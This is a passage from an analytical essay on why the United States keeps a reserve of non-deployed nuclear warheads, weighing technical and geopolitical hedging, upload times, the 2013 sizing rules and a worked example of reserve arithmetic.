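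The historical rate at which defects accumulate also seems to support him. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, an article on the programme that replaced nuclear testing, puts it at less than 1 per cent per quarter-century, which would imply a lifetime of more than 2,000 years. But the article warns against this simple extrapolation because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, while small changes might add up and cause a sudden failure. A rate of defects per weapon also doesn't show whether the faults were scattered or appeared in every copy of a type at once.

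Twenty years without a failure is weaker evidence of improved reliability than it seems. Between 1958 and 1987 the stockpile held between 18 and 28 designs at a time, and three of them failed outright. That is very roughly one failure for every 240 years of service by a single type. At that rate, a stockpile of nine types would have an almost half chance of going two decades without a failure. Certification could also have missed a fault that only a nuclear explosion would reveal.

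The surviving designs give better reasons to think the risk has fallen. They had far more testing than the W47 or the W52, scientists have studied them for decades, and any new faults will most likely develop slowly. In 2019, however, Miles, a fellow at Livermore, put the failure of a single warhead type among the "more likely" challenges to American forces, and the failure of a missile, submarine or bomber among the less likely. He gave no probabilities and said that others could reasonably disagree. A sudden type-wide failure is probably unlikely in any given decade, but there is too little public evidence to estimate the probability.

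### Whether the rest of the force could absorb the loss

Whether the second premise holds depends on which type fails. If the deployed submarine warheads are split between types in the same proportions as the whole submarine stock, about 780 of them are W76s and 190 are W88s. The land-based missiles carry about 200 W78s and 200 W87s, and the bomber bases hold about 300 weapons of all types. A failure of the W76 would therefore disable nearly half of the 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, while a failure of any other type would disable less than a fifth.

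In 2013 the Obama administration concluded that the United States could protect itself and its allies with up to a third fewer deployed strategic warheads than New START allowed, a cut of about 500. By that standard, the country could have lost any one of the W78, W87 or W88 and still had enough warheads without using the reserve. Only the failure of the W76 would have left it short. However, the administration intended to make the cut together with Russia, and Russian and Chinese forces have changed since.

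A count of warheads doesn't show what particular weapons can do. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for preserving qualities of the force such as its ability to survive a first strike, penetrate defences and respond quickly, rather than the number of warheads deployed. Most W76s are on submarines, the hardest part of the force to destroy. The low-yield W76-2 is a version of the same design, so a fault in the W76 would probably affect it too. Miles regards the W76-2 as the only American weapon that combines a low yield, a fast response and a good chance of getting through defences. More high-yield warheads on other missiles would not replace it.

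### Whether repair would take too long

The United States got through the failures of the W47, the W52 and the W68 without a large reserve. According to the 2008 paper, the country relied instead during the Cold War on a big deployed force and on factories that could fix a serious fault quickly. These failures are the best historical evidence that warhead types fail, but they are also evidence that a country with working factories can manage without a technical hedge. The government adopted the reserve after it closed its pit factory in 1989, halted warhead production and stopped testing.

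Repairs are much slower now. The first W76-1 entered the stockpile in 2008, and the programme finished in January 2019. An emergency programme would presumably go faster than this planned one, but ten years is a long time for half the deployed force to be in doubt. A fault in the pit would be worse. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reports that Los Alamos has a target of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. At that rate, replacing the pits of 780 warheads would take 13 years.

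Miller and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can make an exact copy of an old warhead. Batches of material differ, and written specifications leave out things that the original workers knew. The rebuilt W68 had surprised designers with long experience of nuclear tests, and their successors would have to judge rebuilt warheads without nuclear tests. Kidder thought the designs could tolerate such differences. If he was right, repairs could restore confidence as soon as the factories finished them, but if Miller was right, the military might want to keep a substitute type in store even after the repair.

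Whether a repair takes too long depends on how early the fault is found. Livermore found the W68's decaying explosive before the warheads stopped working, and it had time to rebuild them. A fault that takes 20 years to become serious leaves time for a ten-year repair. The third premise is strongest for a fault that disables a warhead type before anyone notices it, but surveillance and decades of study have probably made such faults rarer.

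### Whether a sound substitute is in store

The last premise is about which warheads fit which missiles and aircraft. DoD's 2020 handbook lists the current types and those planned for the near future:

| Carrier | Current types | Planned types |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | W76, W88 | W76, W88 |
| Land-based missiles | W78, W87-0 | W87-0, W87-1 |
| Bomber cruise missiles | W80-1 | W80-4 |
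| Bombs for bombers | B61, B83 | B61-12 |

Each kind of ballistic missile has two types of warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, planners wanted two so that a defect in one type could not cripple a leg of the triad. The cruise missile has only one type of warhead, but bombers can carry bombs instead.

Under the 2013 rule, the United States would replace a failed warhead type with another from the same leg of the triad, or from a different leg if the stockpile has too few. It has too few to replace the W76. The only other submarine warhead is the W88, and no more than about 190 are in reserve, enough to replace a quarter of the deployed W76s. The United States would have to make up the rest by loading extra weapons onto bombers, within weeks, and onto land-based missiles, over several years. Bombers and missile silos are easier to attack than submarines at sea, so these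 weapons would be less protected than the W76s they replaced.

For land-based missiles, the reserve mainly insures against a failure of the W87, which about 400 stored W78s could replace. If the W78 failed, the stored W78s would have the same fault. The most likely substitutes would then be the roughly 340 W87s that may be in storage outside the stockpile, but the government wants those for building the W87-1.

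The W87-1 is due to replace the W78 from about 2030. Both land-based warheads will then belong to the W87 family, and a weakness in the basic design could affect both. The W87-1 will have newly made pits, which should at least protect it from faults due to old plutonium. The federation objected on similar grounds to an earlier plan for a joint warhead for land-based and submarine missiles. The plan would have cut the number of warhead types on those missiles from four to three, and a failure of the joint warhead would have affected two legs of the triad at once. The federation pointed out that the military might then have needed a larger reserve of the remaining types.

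The 2013 rule provides for the failure of one type at a time, but refurbishment can also give different types the same weak part. In 2019 some commercial capacitors, small components that store electric charge, did not meet reliability requirements in stress tests. Seapower's *Concerns Over Component Reliability Delay Trident Nuclear Warhead Upgrade* reported that they were meant for both an update of the W88 and the new B61-12 bomb. On the advice of an expert panel, the NNSA delayed both programmes and replaced the parts. If the capacitors had failed in service, the United States could have lost both the W88, the W76's only substitute on submarines, and many of the bombs for its bombers.

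## Insurance against a sudden worsening of relations

The United States keeps its geopolitical hedge in case world events "require a more robust deterrence posture", as the Departments of Defense and Energy put it in *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*. A technical hedge requires warheads of a different type, but a geopolitical hedge can use any working warhead that a missile or bomber has room for. For example, a stored W76 can enlarge the deployed force as well as any other submarine warhead, even though it would not help if the W76 type failed.

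The case for a geopolitical hedge depends on four claims. The first is that some change could make the deployed force too small. The second is that this change would come faster than the United States could build new warheads, and the third is that it would come slowly enough for crews to load the stored ones. The fourth is that the extra warheads would make Russia or China act differently.

### The dangers named in each review

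In 1994 the United States was guarding against a reversal of reform in Russia. The next Nuclear Posture Review, in December 2001, said the country no longer planned its forces "as though Russia presented merely a smaller version" of the Soviet threat. The George W. Bush administration classed possible crises as "immediate, potential, or unexpected" contingencies.

The review was classified, but parts of it leaked in 2002. An immediate contingency was a danger everyone recognized, such as a North Korean attack on South Korea. A potential one was plausible but further off, such as a new hostile coalition armed with weapons of mass destruction. An unexpected one came without warning, such as a hostile group taking over an existing nuclear arsenal. The deployed force was supposed to deal with immediate and unexpected contingencies, and the reserve with potential ones. A conflict with Russia was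 "plausible" but "not expected".

Under this scheme, the United States would meet a sudden shock with the warheads already deployed and keep the reserve for slower dangers. The two departments kept this distinction in 2008. They gave a "severe deterioration" in relations with a major power, ending in nuclear threats, as an example of an emergency that the planned deployed force could meet. They wanted to be able to deploy additional warheads in response to "growing, resurgent or recidivist military powers". The officials who planned the geopolitical hedge in those years therefore mostly expected to use it against a gradual change, although it is often described as insurance against a sudden one.

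Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's Secretary of Defense, described the reserve in 2002 as "insurance against the re-emergence of a hostile peer competitor". Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, quotes the phrase in *Facilitating the Upload of Nuclear Weapons*. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration kept the ability to upload warheads in case of "a fundamental deterioration of the security environment". It also kept this ability in its 2013 guidance.

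The first Trump administration went further in 2018 and made hedging one of four formal roles of nuclear weapons, alongside deterring attack, reassuring allies, and achieving American aims if deterrence failed. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, an assessment for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes the new role as the "capacity to hedge against an uncertain future" (Dodge 2024). This wording named no country or event, and because the future is always uncertain, nothing could ever show that the hedge was no longer needed.

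The Biden administration dropped the role in its October 2022 review, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Dodge found the timing puzzling, and Trachtenberg complained that the change overturned decades of policy under both parties. But the administration did not say whether the change would affect the forces. There is little sign that it did, because the reserve was almost the same size in 2026 as in 2023.

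In October 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress advised the government to prepare to upload some of its hedge warheads. Trachtenberg points out that Rumsfeld had wanted insurance against one hostile peer and that the United States now faces two.

### How many deployed warheads are enough

In 2012 the Pentagon told Congress that Russia could not gain a "militarily significant advantage" by any plausible expansion of its strategic forces, even if it cheated on New START or broke out of the treaty. The main reason was that some American submarines are always at sea, and extra warheads would not help Russia find them. Available submarines now carry an average of about 80 warheads each, so even four could retaliate with more than 300.

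This finding weakens the case for the hedge, because a Russian breakout is one of the events the hedge was meant to insure against. If the deployed force could withstand the worst plausible breakout, the United States would have no military need to respond with more warheads, though it might still have a political need. In 2008 the two departments argued that allies must not see American forces as inferior to those of other nuclear powers, whatever the military consequences.

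The 2012 finding was about Russia alone. China now has more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). John Plumb, an assistant secretary of defense in the Biden administration, said China could have about 1,500 by 2035. That would still be fewer than the 1,770 the United States has deployed today. Those who want a larger force worry about facing both countries together, or about one of them taking advantage of a US war with the other.

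Whether the United States needs more warheads for two rivals than for one depends on what the warheads are for. If the purpose is retaliation, it needs enough weapons that would survive an attack to threaten what each government values most. A second rival adds such targets, but their number doesn't rise each time China builds another missile. If the purpose is to destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be used, which planners call damage limitation, every new missile is a new target.

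A planner who wants to limit damage can find the present US force too small, while one who wants only to retaliate finds it ample. Dodge reports that by early 2023 China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, which has 450 silos. Aiming two warheads at each Chinese launcher would take at least 900 of the 1,670 deployed US strategic warheads, before any were aimed at Russia. This is a rough illustration, because some of the launchers may be empty and others can move.

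The Pentagon may soon give damage limitation less weight in a Nuclear Strategy Review led by Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to put more emphasis on shorter-range weapons and limited strikes, and cites an NBC News report that the review will play down damage limitation. The association, which favours arms reductions, thinks this could remove the justification for a larger strategic force. The Biden administration had expected to need a larger force within a few years, and some members of Congress want one now. One senior congressional staffer told NBC that the study was far out of line with Trump's position on nuclear weapons.

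Colby said in August that "we and China both have nuclear weapons", so neither country could "absolutely dominate". If the final guidance follows that reasoning, the claim that the deployed force could become too small will lose its main military support. Giltner (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes expansion in *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons*.

The 2012 finding would no longer hold if Russia or China learned to track submarines at sea. The United States might then have too few surviving warheads, but uploading would be a poor remedy because about half of the reserve is designed for submarine missiles.

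### Warning time and new production

The two departments wrote in 2008 that "political intentions can change overnight". Enlarging an arsenal takes longer, especially if a country has to build new warheads rather than deploy ones it has in storage.

Russia could expand fastest by loading stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them, as the United States plans to do. The 2023 commission found that Russia had "added substantial warhead upload capacity" to its missiles and had spare capacity in its factories. The United States might also be slow to notice such an expansion, because Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped admitting inspectors. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not confirm Russia's compliance for 2024, and that Russia might have slightly exceeded the treaty's limit on deployed warheads for parts of that year.

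The United States would most need existing warheads if Russia added stored warheads to its deployed missiles, because no American factory could build new ones fast enough to keep up. But the Pentagon judged in 2012 that this would bring Russia no significant advantage. The deployed force could therefore probably withstand the danger that most justifies keeping a reserve for speed.

China's expansion is slower and gives more warning. To grow from 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, China would have to add about 100 a year. The 60 pits a year planned for Los Alamos would not be enough to match that warhead for warhead. But the United States has known about the expansion for years, and the Pentagon has published forecasts of it. In 2008 the two departments argued that the planned deployed force was large enough to give "substantial warning and response time" if another power tried to catch up. Against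 China, then, the reserve makes up for a lack of American factories more than a lack of warning.

Peters and Glickman (2026) make that argument openly in *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, also for the Heritage Foundation. They expect new American weapons production to yield little before the 2030s and want to use the reserve in the meantime. They propose converting stored warheads to fit delivery systems that now carry conventional weapons, rather than putting more warheads on Minuteman and Trident missiles.

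### Upload times by leg

In 2008, the two departments estimated how long it would take to bring the planned deployed force of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads to full readiness, and how long it would take to increase the force well beyond that size. Only part of the planned force is ready to fire on a normal day. Putting bombers on alert and sending more submarines to sea would make the rest available within "a few weeks to months", without using the reserve. Increasing the force well beyond its planned size would take "a few years, at a minimum". The departments still thought this much quicker and cheaper than building new warheads and missiles.

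Knox's 2026 estimates are shorter for bombers (weeks) and submarines (about six months), but Knox too expects the work on land-based missiles to take several years.

The condition of the warheads may explain part of the gap between the two sets of estimates. In 2008 the refurbishment of the W76, the most numerous type, had barely begun. Slow uploading also strengthened the departments' case for a new warhead and new factories. Nobody has tested either set of estimates by uploading a large part of the force.

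For land-based missiles, even the amount of work is uncertain. The military news site TWZ reports in *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* that some Minuteman IIIs would need a different payload bus, the part that holds the warheads and releases them one by one. It adds that it is unclear how many W87 warheads one missile can carry.

A report described in the Washington Times (2025) was more confident. It estimated that uploading could raise the number of Minuteman warheads from 400 to about 1,000, for about $100 million over several years. The cost would be low because it covered only transport and installation. But the military has only 400 of the 600 extra warheads in reserve for these missiles. The other 200 would probably have to come from the W87s that may be in storage outside the stockpile. Dodge, who also favours a stronger force, expects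 the work to be slow and costly.

Before New START expired, General Thomas Bussiere, then in charge of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said his command was ready to add warheads to both. "We have the capability and capacity to do it," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. His statement suggests that the Air Force could begin promptly, but it gives no date for finishing the work.

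The supply of warheads limits submarines more than the room for missiles does. The Navy closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each Ohio-class boat to comply with New START. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that Russian officials complained about how little the Navy had altered the tubes, part of a wider Russian complaint that American reserves threaten a breakout from treaty limits. Reopening the tubes on all 14 boats would make room for 56 more missiles. But the stored submarine warheads would only just fill the empty places on the missiles already available, so adding missiles would only let the Navy spread the same warheads across more of them.

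The same is true of the bombers. The Air Force says it could make all its B-52s capable of carrying nuclear weapons again, but the number of stored bombs and cruise missiles would stay the same. Dodge doubts that there would be enough cruise missiles.

The submarine fleet will also have less room for warheads. The Columbia class, which is to replace the Ohio class, will have 12 boats with 16 missile tubes each, for a total of 192, compared with 280 in use on the present fleet. Unless the Navy buys more boats, there will be no room for some of the warheads now in reserve.

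These times rule out most uses of the reserve in a crisis. In a confrontation lasting a few days, the United States would have only the weapons it had already deployed. In one lasting a month, it could add bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases, which are among the easiest parts of the force to attack. To upload the submarines in less than six months, the Navy would have to call boats back from patrol when it most wanted them hidden at sea.

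The reserve is much better suited to a change that takes a year or more, such as a sustained Russian build-up. The United States could then load reserve warheads onto its bombers and submarines in time, and perhaps onto some of its land-based missiles. A change that took 15 or 20 years would leave time to build new warheads, if the country had restored its factories.

### Effects on Russia and China

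Even if the United States could upload its reserve warheads in time, they would be worth having only if they changed what another government did. The Washington Times quotes the 2025 report as calling upload "likely the only way" to enlarge the force enough for deterrence in the near term. According to the Arms Control Association, supporters of a larger force believe that superiority in strategic weapons makes smaller nuclear threats credible, because an enemy that expects to lose an all-out nuclear war would hesitate to respond to a limited strike. Uploading the whole reserve would roughly double the deployed strategic force, so on this view it could change what an enemy did.

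In a related prediction in 2008, the two departments argued that a deployed force of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads would keep enough of a lead to discourage countries with growing arsenals from starting a nuclear competition, because a rival would see that the cost of catching up was very high. China has expanded its arsenal anyway. Supporters of the theory can say that the United States did not keep the lead it had planned, because New START later reduced the American force below that range, but the lead was still large. The federation's count of 1,770 deployed warheads is almost three times China's entire arsenal today, and the ratio was higher when the expansion began.

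China's buildup despite the American lead is evidence against the idea that a lead in numbers is enough to prevent a competition, and the argument for uploading relies on a similar idea. But the buildup doesn't prove that more American warheads would have no effect. China might have built even more without the American lead, or its leaders might have been responding to American missile defences or conventional weapons.

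Dodge cites deterrence expert Greg Weaver's remark that the adversary has "the only vote" in deterrence. By that standard, the case for uploading needs evidence about how Russian and Chinese leaders would interpret it. Balzer tries to supply some by including, among his reasons for uploading, what adversaries have concluded about land-based missiles with several warheads. If such missiles worry Russian or Chinese planners more than an equal number of warheads elsewhere, uploading them might have the largest effect, even though they take the longest to upload. But those planners might also be tempted to strike the missiles first, which was a reason for reducing each Minuteman to one warhead.

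Uploading could also provoke a response that cancels out its benefit. Trachtenberg wants Congress to state that any American upload would be a reaction to Russian and Chinese programmes and not their cause, but Russia and China might not accept that. Russia could upload its own stored warheads, leaving both countries with larger deployed forces and smaller reserves without either having gained an advantage.

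Keeping a large reserve may also make it harder to limit China's build-up by agreement. AP reports that Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but that China has little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. Fewer than 1,800 of the American warheads are deployed, and the rest are in reserve or retired.

Uploading may not affect the adversary behaviour that most concerns the Pentagon. Colby has called for nuclear options proportionate to regional crises in which American survival is not at stake. Correll said that closer integration of conventional, short-range nuclear and strategic forces was meant to make adversaries less willing to use nuclear weapons in a region. Putting more 90-kiloton warheads on Trident missiles would contribute little to either aim. Peters and Glickman's proposal to convert stored warheads fits these aims better,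 but it would use the reserve to create new kinds of weapon rather than enlarge the existing force.

This claim has the least evidence of the four. Officials can estimate how long an upload would take and how many warheads it would add, but they have to rely largely on judgement to predict how another government would respond. The one prediction that can be checked proved inaccurate.

### Events since 2022

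By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two of the four dangers that officials had in mind in 1994 had clearly come true. Russia had reversed its reforms and had a hostile authoritarian government. A third danger, the end of progress in arms control, followed when Russia suspended New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

It is less clear whether the remaining danger, a Russian nuclear build-up, has occurred. Dodge put Russia's modernization programme at about 89 per cent complete in early 2024, and Russia has developed new kinds of delivery system, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But replacing old weapons does not necessarily increase the number deployed, and the State Department suspected Russia of exceeding the treaty limit by only a small amount.

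Most of what the United States insured against in 1994 has since happened. Yet the Biden administration kept to the New START limit after Russia suspended the treaty. In August 2025, Trachtenberg objected that the United States was still restricting itself unilaterally and urged Congress to stop paying for compliance and to fund uploading.

Trump let New START lapse. He called it "badly negotiated" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) and said that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Marco Rubio, his Secretary of State, rejected the charge that the United States was starting an arms race and said that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. In a statement quoted in *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, the American government said that the country retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity", meaning the stored warheads,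 which it could use "if directed by the President".

At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of a "historically dangerous strategic environment". Balzer was still arguing for an upload in late October, and by early December 2026 the administration had not announced a decision to begin one. The military could have started one without saying so, since the United States no longer publishes treaty data on its deployed warheads.

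Relations between the leaders had meanwhile become friendlier. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks. Trump called Putin "my friend", and Xi described relations with the United States as "generally stable and improved". The meeting was mildly good news if the hedge insures against hostile leaders, but it changed almost nothing if the hedge insures against larger arsenals and the loss of limits on them.

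Unlike an ordinary insurance policy, the geopolitical hedge has never had a definition of the loss it covers. Official descriptions have been as broad as "major geostrategic changes" in 1994 and an "uncertain future" in 2018. Presidents have therefore been free to keep the reserve warheads in storage even when relations collapsed. The simplest explanation for why they did so is that successive administrations thought the deployed force was still large enough, as the Pentagon had found in 2012. They may also have wanted to avoid a Russian response, or to save the reserve for bargaining.

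Uploading the reserve warheads would also use up the reserve, so Trachtenberg wants the Department of Defense to create a new one if it deploys the old one, in case relations get worse still. He also wants the NNSA to speed up pit production for the new reserve. Federal law requires the agency to be able to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. At that rate, making new pits for a reserve the size of today's would take about 24 years.

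## How many reserve warheads the two reasons require

The size of the reserve depends on which warheads can replace which, and on whether one stored warhead can count towards both reasons. Strict rules on these points require a reserve larger than the deployed force, while looser rules require one about half the size of the deployed force. The Obama administration set rules on both points in June 2013, and they remain the clearest public account of how the US government sizes its reserve.

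### The 2010 review's example

The administration's earlier aim was more general. The Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010, quoted in Oelrich (2013), *U.S. Nuclear Force Structure and Deep Reductions*, called for keeping some ability to load stored warheads onto missiles or bombers "as a hedge against technical or geopolitical surprise". The review gave the example of a fault in one type of land-based missile warhead. The military could replace the faulty type with the other land-based type, load more warheads onto submarine missiles or bombers, or do both.

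The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2010) listed about 250 W78s and 250 W87s for the 450 Minuteman missiles then in service, so a fault in either type would have taken half of the land-based warheads out of service. Spare W87s were available to replace the W78s because only some of the W87s from the MX, a retired missile that had carried ten warheads, had moved to the Minuteman.

This was one of the easier failures to cover because the two types were about equal in number and fit the same missile. The administration gave no figures and did not say which kind of replacement it preferred.

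### The rules of June 2013

The presidential guidance of June 2013 is secret, but the Pentagon sent Congress a nine-page summary. The basic rule is that the reserve must cover one failed warhead type or delivery system "at a time". This keeps the reserve small because planners need enough warheads for the worst single failure, rather than for all possible failures combined.

The second rule was to replace a failed warhead type with warheads from the same leg where possible. The third was to use warheads from another leg where the stockpile was too small for that.

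Kristensen took this to mean that the military would store enough warheads for both kinds of substitution, and he expected the reserve to stay large (*New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Federation of American Scientists). But the two rules can also be read as a first choice and a fallback, which would require fewer warheads.

Under the fourth rule, the military could keep unrefurbished warheads in case a refurbishment went wrong, but only until it trusted the new version. Kristensen found this "a little cryptic", since he could not see why the military would do anything else, and guessed that the aim was to stop it from keeping old warheads longer than necessary. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2015 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2014) applied the same idea to the B83 bomb. Officials would pursue its retirement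 once they had confidence in the B61-12, which was to replace four older versions of the B61.

The last rule combined the two reasons for a reserve. According to the Pentagon, a reserve "sized and ready to address these technical risks" would also let the United States upload more weapons in response to geopolitical developments. Kristensen understood this to mean that the reserve now needed one category of warheads instead of two, with no separate number for the geopolitical hedge.

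### A worked example

An invented force shows how these rules affect the number of reserve warheads. Suppose the force has no bombers, its submarine missiles carry 700 warheads of type A and 300 of type B, and its land-based missiles carry 200 each of types C and D. These totals are close to those of the real missile force, since the Congressional Research Service estimates that the submarines carry around 1,000 warheads.

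| Type | Deployed | Reserve if substitutes must come from the same leg | Reserve if any type can replace any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (submarine) | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| B (submarine) | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| C (land) | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| D (land) | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,400 | 700 |

If a warhead can be replaced only by the other type in its leg, the 700 As require 700 stored Bs, the 300 Bs require 300 stored As, and C and D each require 200 of the other. The reserve is then 1,400 warheads, the same size as the deployed force. The two are equal in any force with two types in each leg, because every deployed warhead requires a stored one of the other type.

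If any type can replace any other, the same stored warhead can cover several failures, since only one happens at a time. The largest loss would be the 700 As, so 700 stored warheads of other types are enough. If B fails, its 400 stored copies fail too, but the 300 stored Cs and Ds are just enough to replace the 300 deployed Bs. If C or D fails, 550 stored warheads still work and only 200 deployed ones need replacing.

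If a type fails, its stored warheads fail too, so the stored warheads of other types must be enough to replace its deployed ones. Let *R* be the total reserve, *r* the number of stored warheads of one type and *d* the number deployed. For each type, *R* − *r* must be at least *d*. Summing this condition over all *n* types shows that *R* must be at least the total number of deployed warheads divided by *n* − 1. *R* must also be at least the number of deployed warheads of the most common type. The minimum reserve is the larger of these two figures. In the example they are 467 and 700, so the minimum is 700, the number of type A warheads deployed.

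All this assumes that the right missiles have room. If A fails, the 400 stored Bs can take the As' places on the submarines, but the land-based missiles may not have room for the 300 Cs and Ds. Oelrich writes that to meet its START I limits, the United States took two of the three warheads off each of the 150 Minuteman missiles at Warren Air Force Base and destroyed the part that carried them, so those missiles could no longer take more than one.

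In January 2013, the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments, adopted the "3+2" strategy to make U.S. warheads more interchangeable. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2014 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2013) introduced it that June. Three "interoperable" warheads, each fitting both submarine and land-based missiles, would replace the four existing types of missile warhead, and aircraft would carry two more types. The Department of Energy expected that three such warheads "with similar deployed numbers" would allow a much smaller technical hedge.

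By the formula above, three interchangeable types need a reserve half the size of the deployed force. For 1,400 deployed warheads that is 700, compared with 1,400 for substitution within each leg. The reserve is smaller because the types are interchangeable. Having similar numbers of each type matters less, because the reserve is still 700 as long as no type makes up more than half the deployed force. Having fewer types increases the reserve needed, since four equal and interchangeable types would need only 467 stored warheads.

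The 2013 rule also covers the failure of a delivery system, and the 700 warheads may not be enough for that. If the land-based missile in the example failed, the 400 stored Bs could replace its 400 warheads, provided the submarines had enough room. If the submarine missile failed, the country would lose the use of 1,000 warheads, and only 300 of the stored warheads would fit another delivery system. Interoperable warheads would help here too, because the warheads from the failed missile would still work and the military could move them to another leg if it had room.

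### One reserve for both reasons

Suppose the same country also wants to be able to deploy 500 more warheads if relations with another power worsen. It needs 1,200 reserve warheads (700 plus 500) if it keeps separate reserves, but only 700 if it keeps a shared one, because the 500 can come from the 700. The warhead types again have to match the empty places. Land-based missiles could take the 300 Cs and Ds, and the submarines would need room for 200 Bs.

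Sharing one reserve saves 500 warheads, but the country can no longer count on using it for both purposes at once. If A fails during a crisis, all 700 stored warheads go to replace it, leaving none for expansion. None are left if B fails, either. If C or D fails, 350 sound warheads remain, which is 150 fewer than expansion requires.

The order of events doesn't change the total. If the country has already uploaded 500 warheads when A fails, the deployed force falls from 1,900 to 1,200, and the last 200 stored warheads bring it back to 1,400. In the worst case, then, a shared reserve is enough to restore the original force but not to enlarge it.

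How much this matters depends on how likely the two events are to coincide. Their direct causes are largely unrelated, since the rate at which an explosive decomposes doesn't depend on who governs Russia. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a given decade there is a 5 per cent chance that a major warhead type fails and a 20 per cent chance that the need to expand arises. If the two are independent, the chance of both in one decade is 1 per cent. The 500 extra warheads would be needed only in that case.

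A failure and a crisis are probably more likely to overlap than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. A repair could take ten years, so the reserve could still be in use if a crisis began long after the failure. A rival that learned of the failure might take more risks. A government that feared war might hurry refurbished warheads into service before the laboratories had found their faults. It would also bring stored warheads out for inspection and new parts, and might discover old faults at the worst moment, as happened when the B28 bomb was found to be unsafe.

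Even so, separate reserves would be necessary only if the links were strong. If a failure doubled the chance that the country needed to expand its force, the risk of both in one decade would rise from 1 per cent to 2. If both happened, the country would still have its original 1,400 warheads. Sharing a reserve looks reasonable unless that force would be badly inadequate in a crisis. The Pentagon's 2012 judgement about a Russian breakout suggests that the American force would not have been badly inadequate.

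### The actual reserve measured against the rules

The next table applies the rule of substitution within each leg to current U.S. missile warheads. It uses the federation's estimates for 2026 and again assumes that deployed and stored submarine warheads have the same mix of types.

| Type | Deployed | Reserve needed | Reserve held |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76 (submarine) | 780 | 190 | 735 |
| W88 (submarine) | 190 | 780 | 190 |
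| W78 (land) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| W87 (land) | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,325 |

The United States holds almost the right number of missile warheads, but too many are W76s and W78s, and too few are W88s and W87s.

It therefore depends on substituting weapons from other legs. If the W76 failed, about 1,095 stored strategic weapons of other types would remain: 190 W88s, 400 W78s and 505 bombs and cruise missiles for bombers. That is more than the 780 warheads lost, though loading the W78s would take years. If the Trident missile failed, the W78s and the bomber weapons would total 905, slightly fewer than the 970 warheads on the submarines. Some stored warheads are spares, so the true margins are narrower, but the reserve roughly meets the 2013 standard.

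The stored W76s contribute little to that result. They would be most useful if the Minuteman missile failed, because 210 of them and the 190 W88s could together replace its 400 warheads. The technical rule gives no reason to keep the other 500 or so. Some of those are spares or test replacements, and others may be among the warheads due to retire before 2030. The rest make sense mainly as a geopolitical hedge.

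### Whether the new method was cosmetic

In 2013 Kristensen asked whether the Pentagon's "alternative approach" was "cosmetic" or would lead to real cuts. The reserve was already larger than the deployed force, and the same guidance allowed a cut in deployed warheads that would probably have added about 500 to the reserve.

Kristensen thought that a smaller reserve depended on two slow and expensive projects: factories able to build more warheads when needed, and interoperable warheads, which would combine old nuclear parts in new ways. The military would want to keep the old types until it trusted the new ones, which could take years. But he also believed that the military could retire many of the stored warheads much sooner, because he doubted that it would need them for either purpose.

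In 2013 the Department of Energy planned to finish the first interoperable warhead in fiscal year 2025, but a year later it moved the date to 2030. The government eventually gave up on putting the warhead on submarines, and the project became the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles only.

The reserve nevertheless shrank by nearly a quarter. An estimate from about 2014, reprinted by Just International, put it at 2,530 warheads, compared with 2,130 in operational use. By 2023 the reserve had fallen to 1,938. The deployed force fell by about 360 over the same period. Those warheads could have been moved into the reserve, but the total stockpile fell by about 960.

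The totals don't show that the 2013 rules caused these cuts. Other changes could have made old warheads surplus, such as the end of the W76 refurbishment in 2019. The rules seem to have had a limited effect, since the reserve is still slightly larger than the deployed force, as it was in 2013.

Officials also continued to treat expansion as a separate aim. *DOD Officials Update Congress on Nuclear Weapons Program*, published by the US military's news service, DVIDS, reports that Pentagon policy official Elaine Bunn said the force planned under New START preserved a "just-in-case upload capability" for each leg of the nuclear triad. A reserve sized only for technical failures might have left one leg without that ability.

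### Guidance after 2013

Later administrations kept the idea of a hedge but said less in public about its size. The first Trump administration issued new guidance in April 2019. In its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2021), written in 2020, the Department of Defense argued that world events can change what deterrence requires faster than American industry can respond, so the forces, their communications and the factories all had to be flexible. Soofer and Costlow (2022), in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, found that both this report and the 2013 one supported hedging against technical and geopolitical developments.

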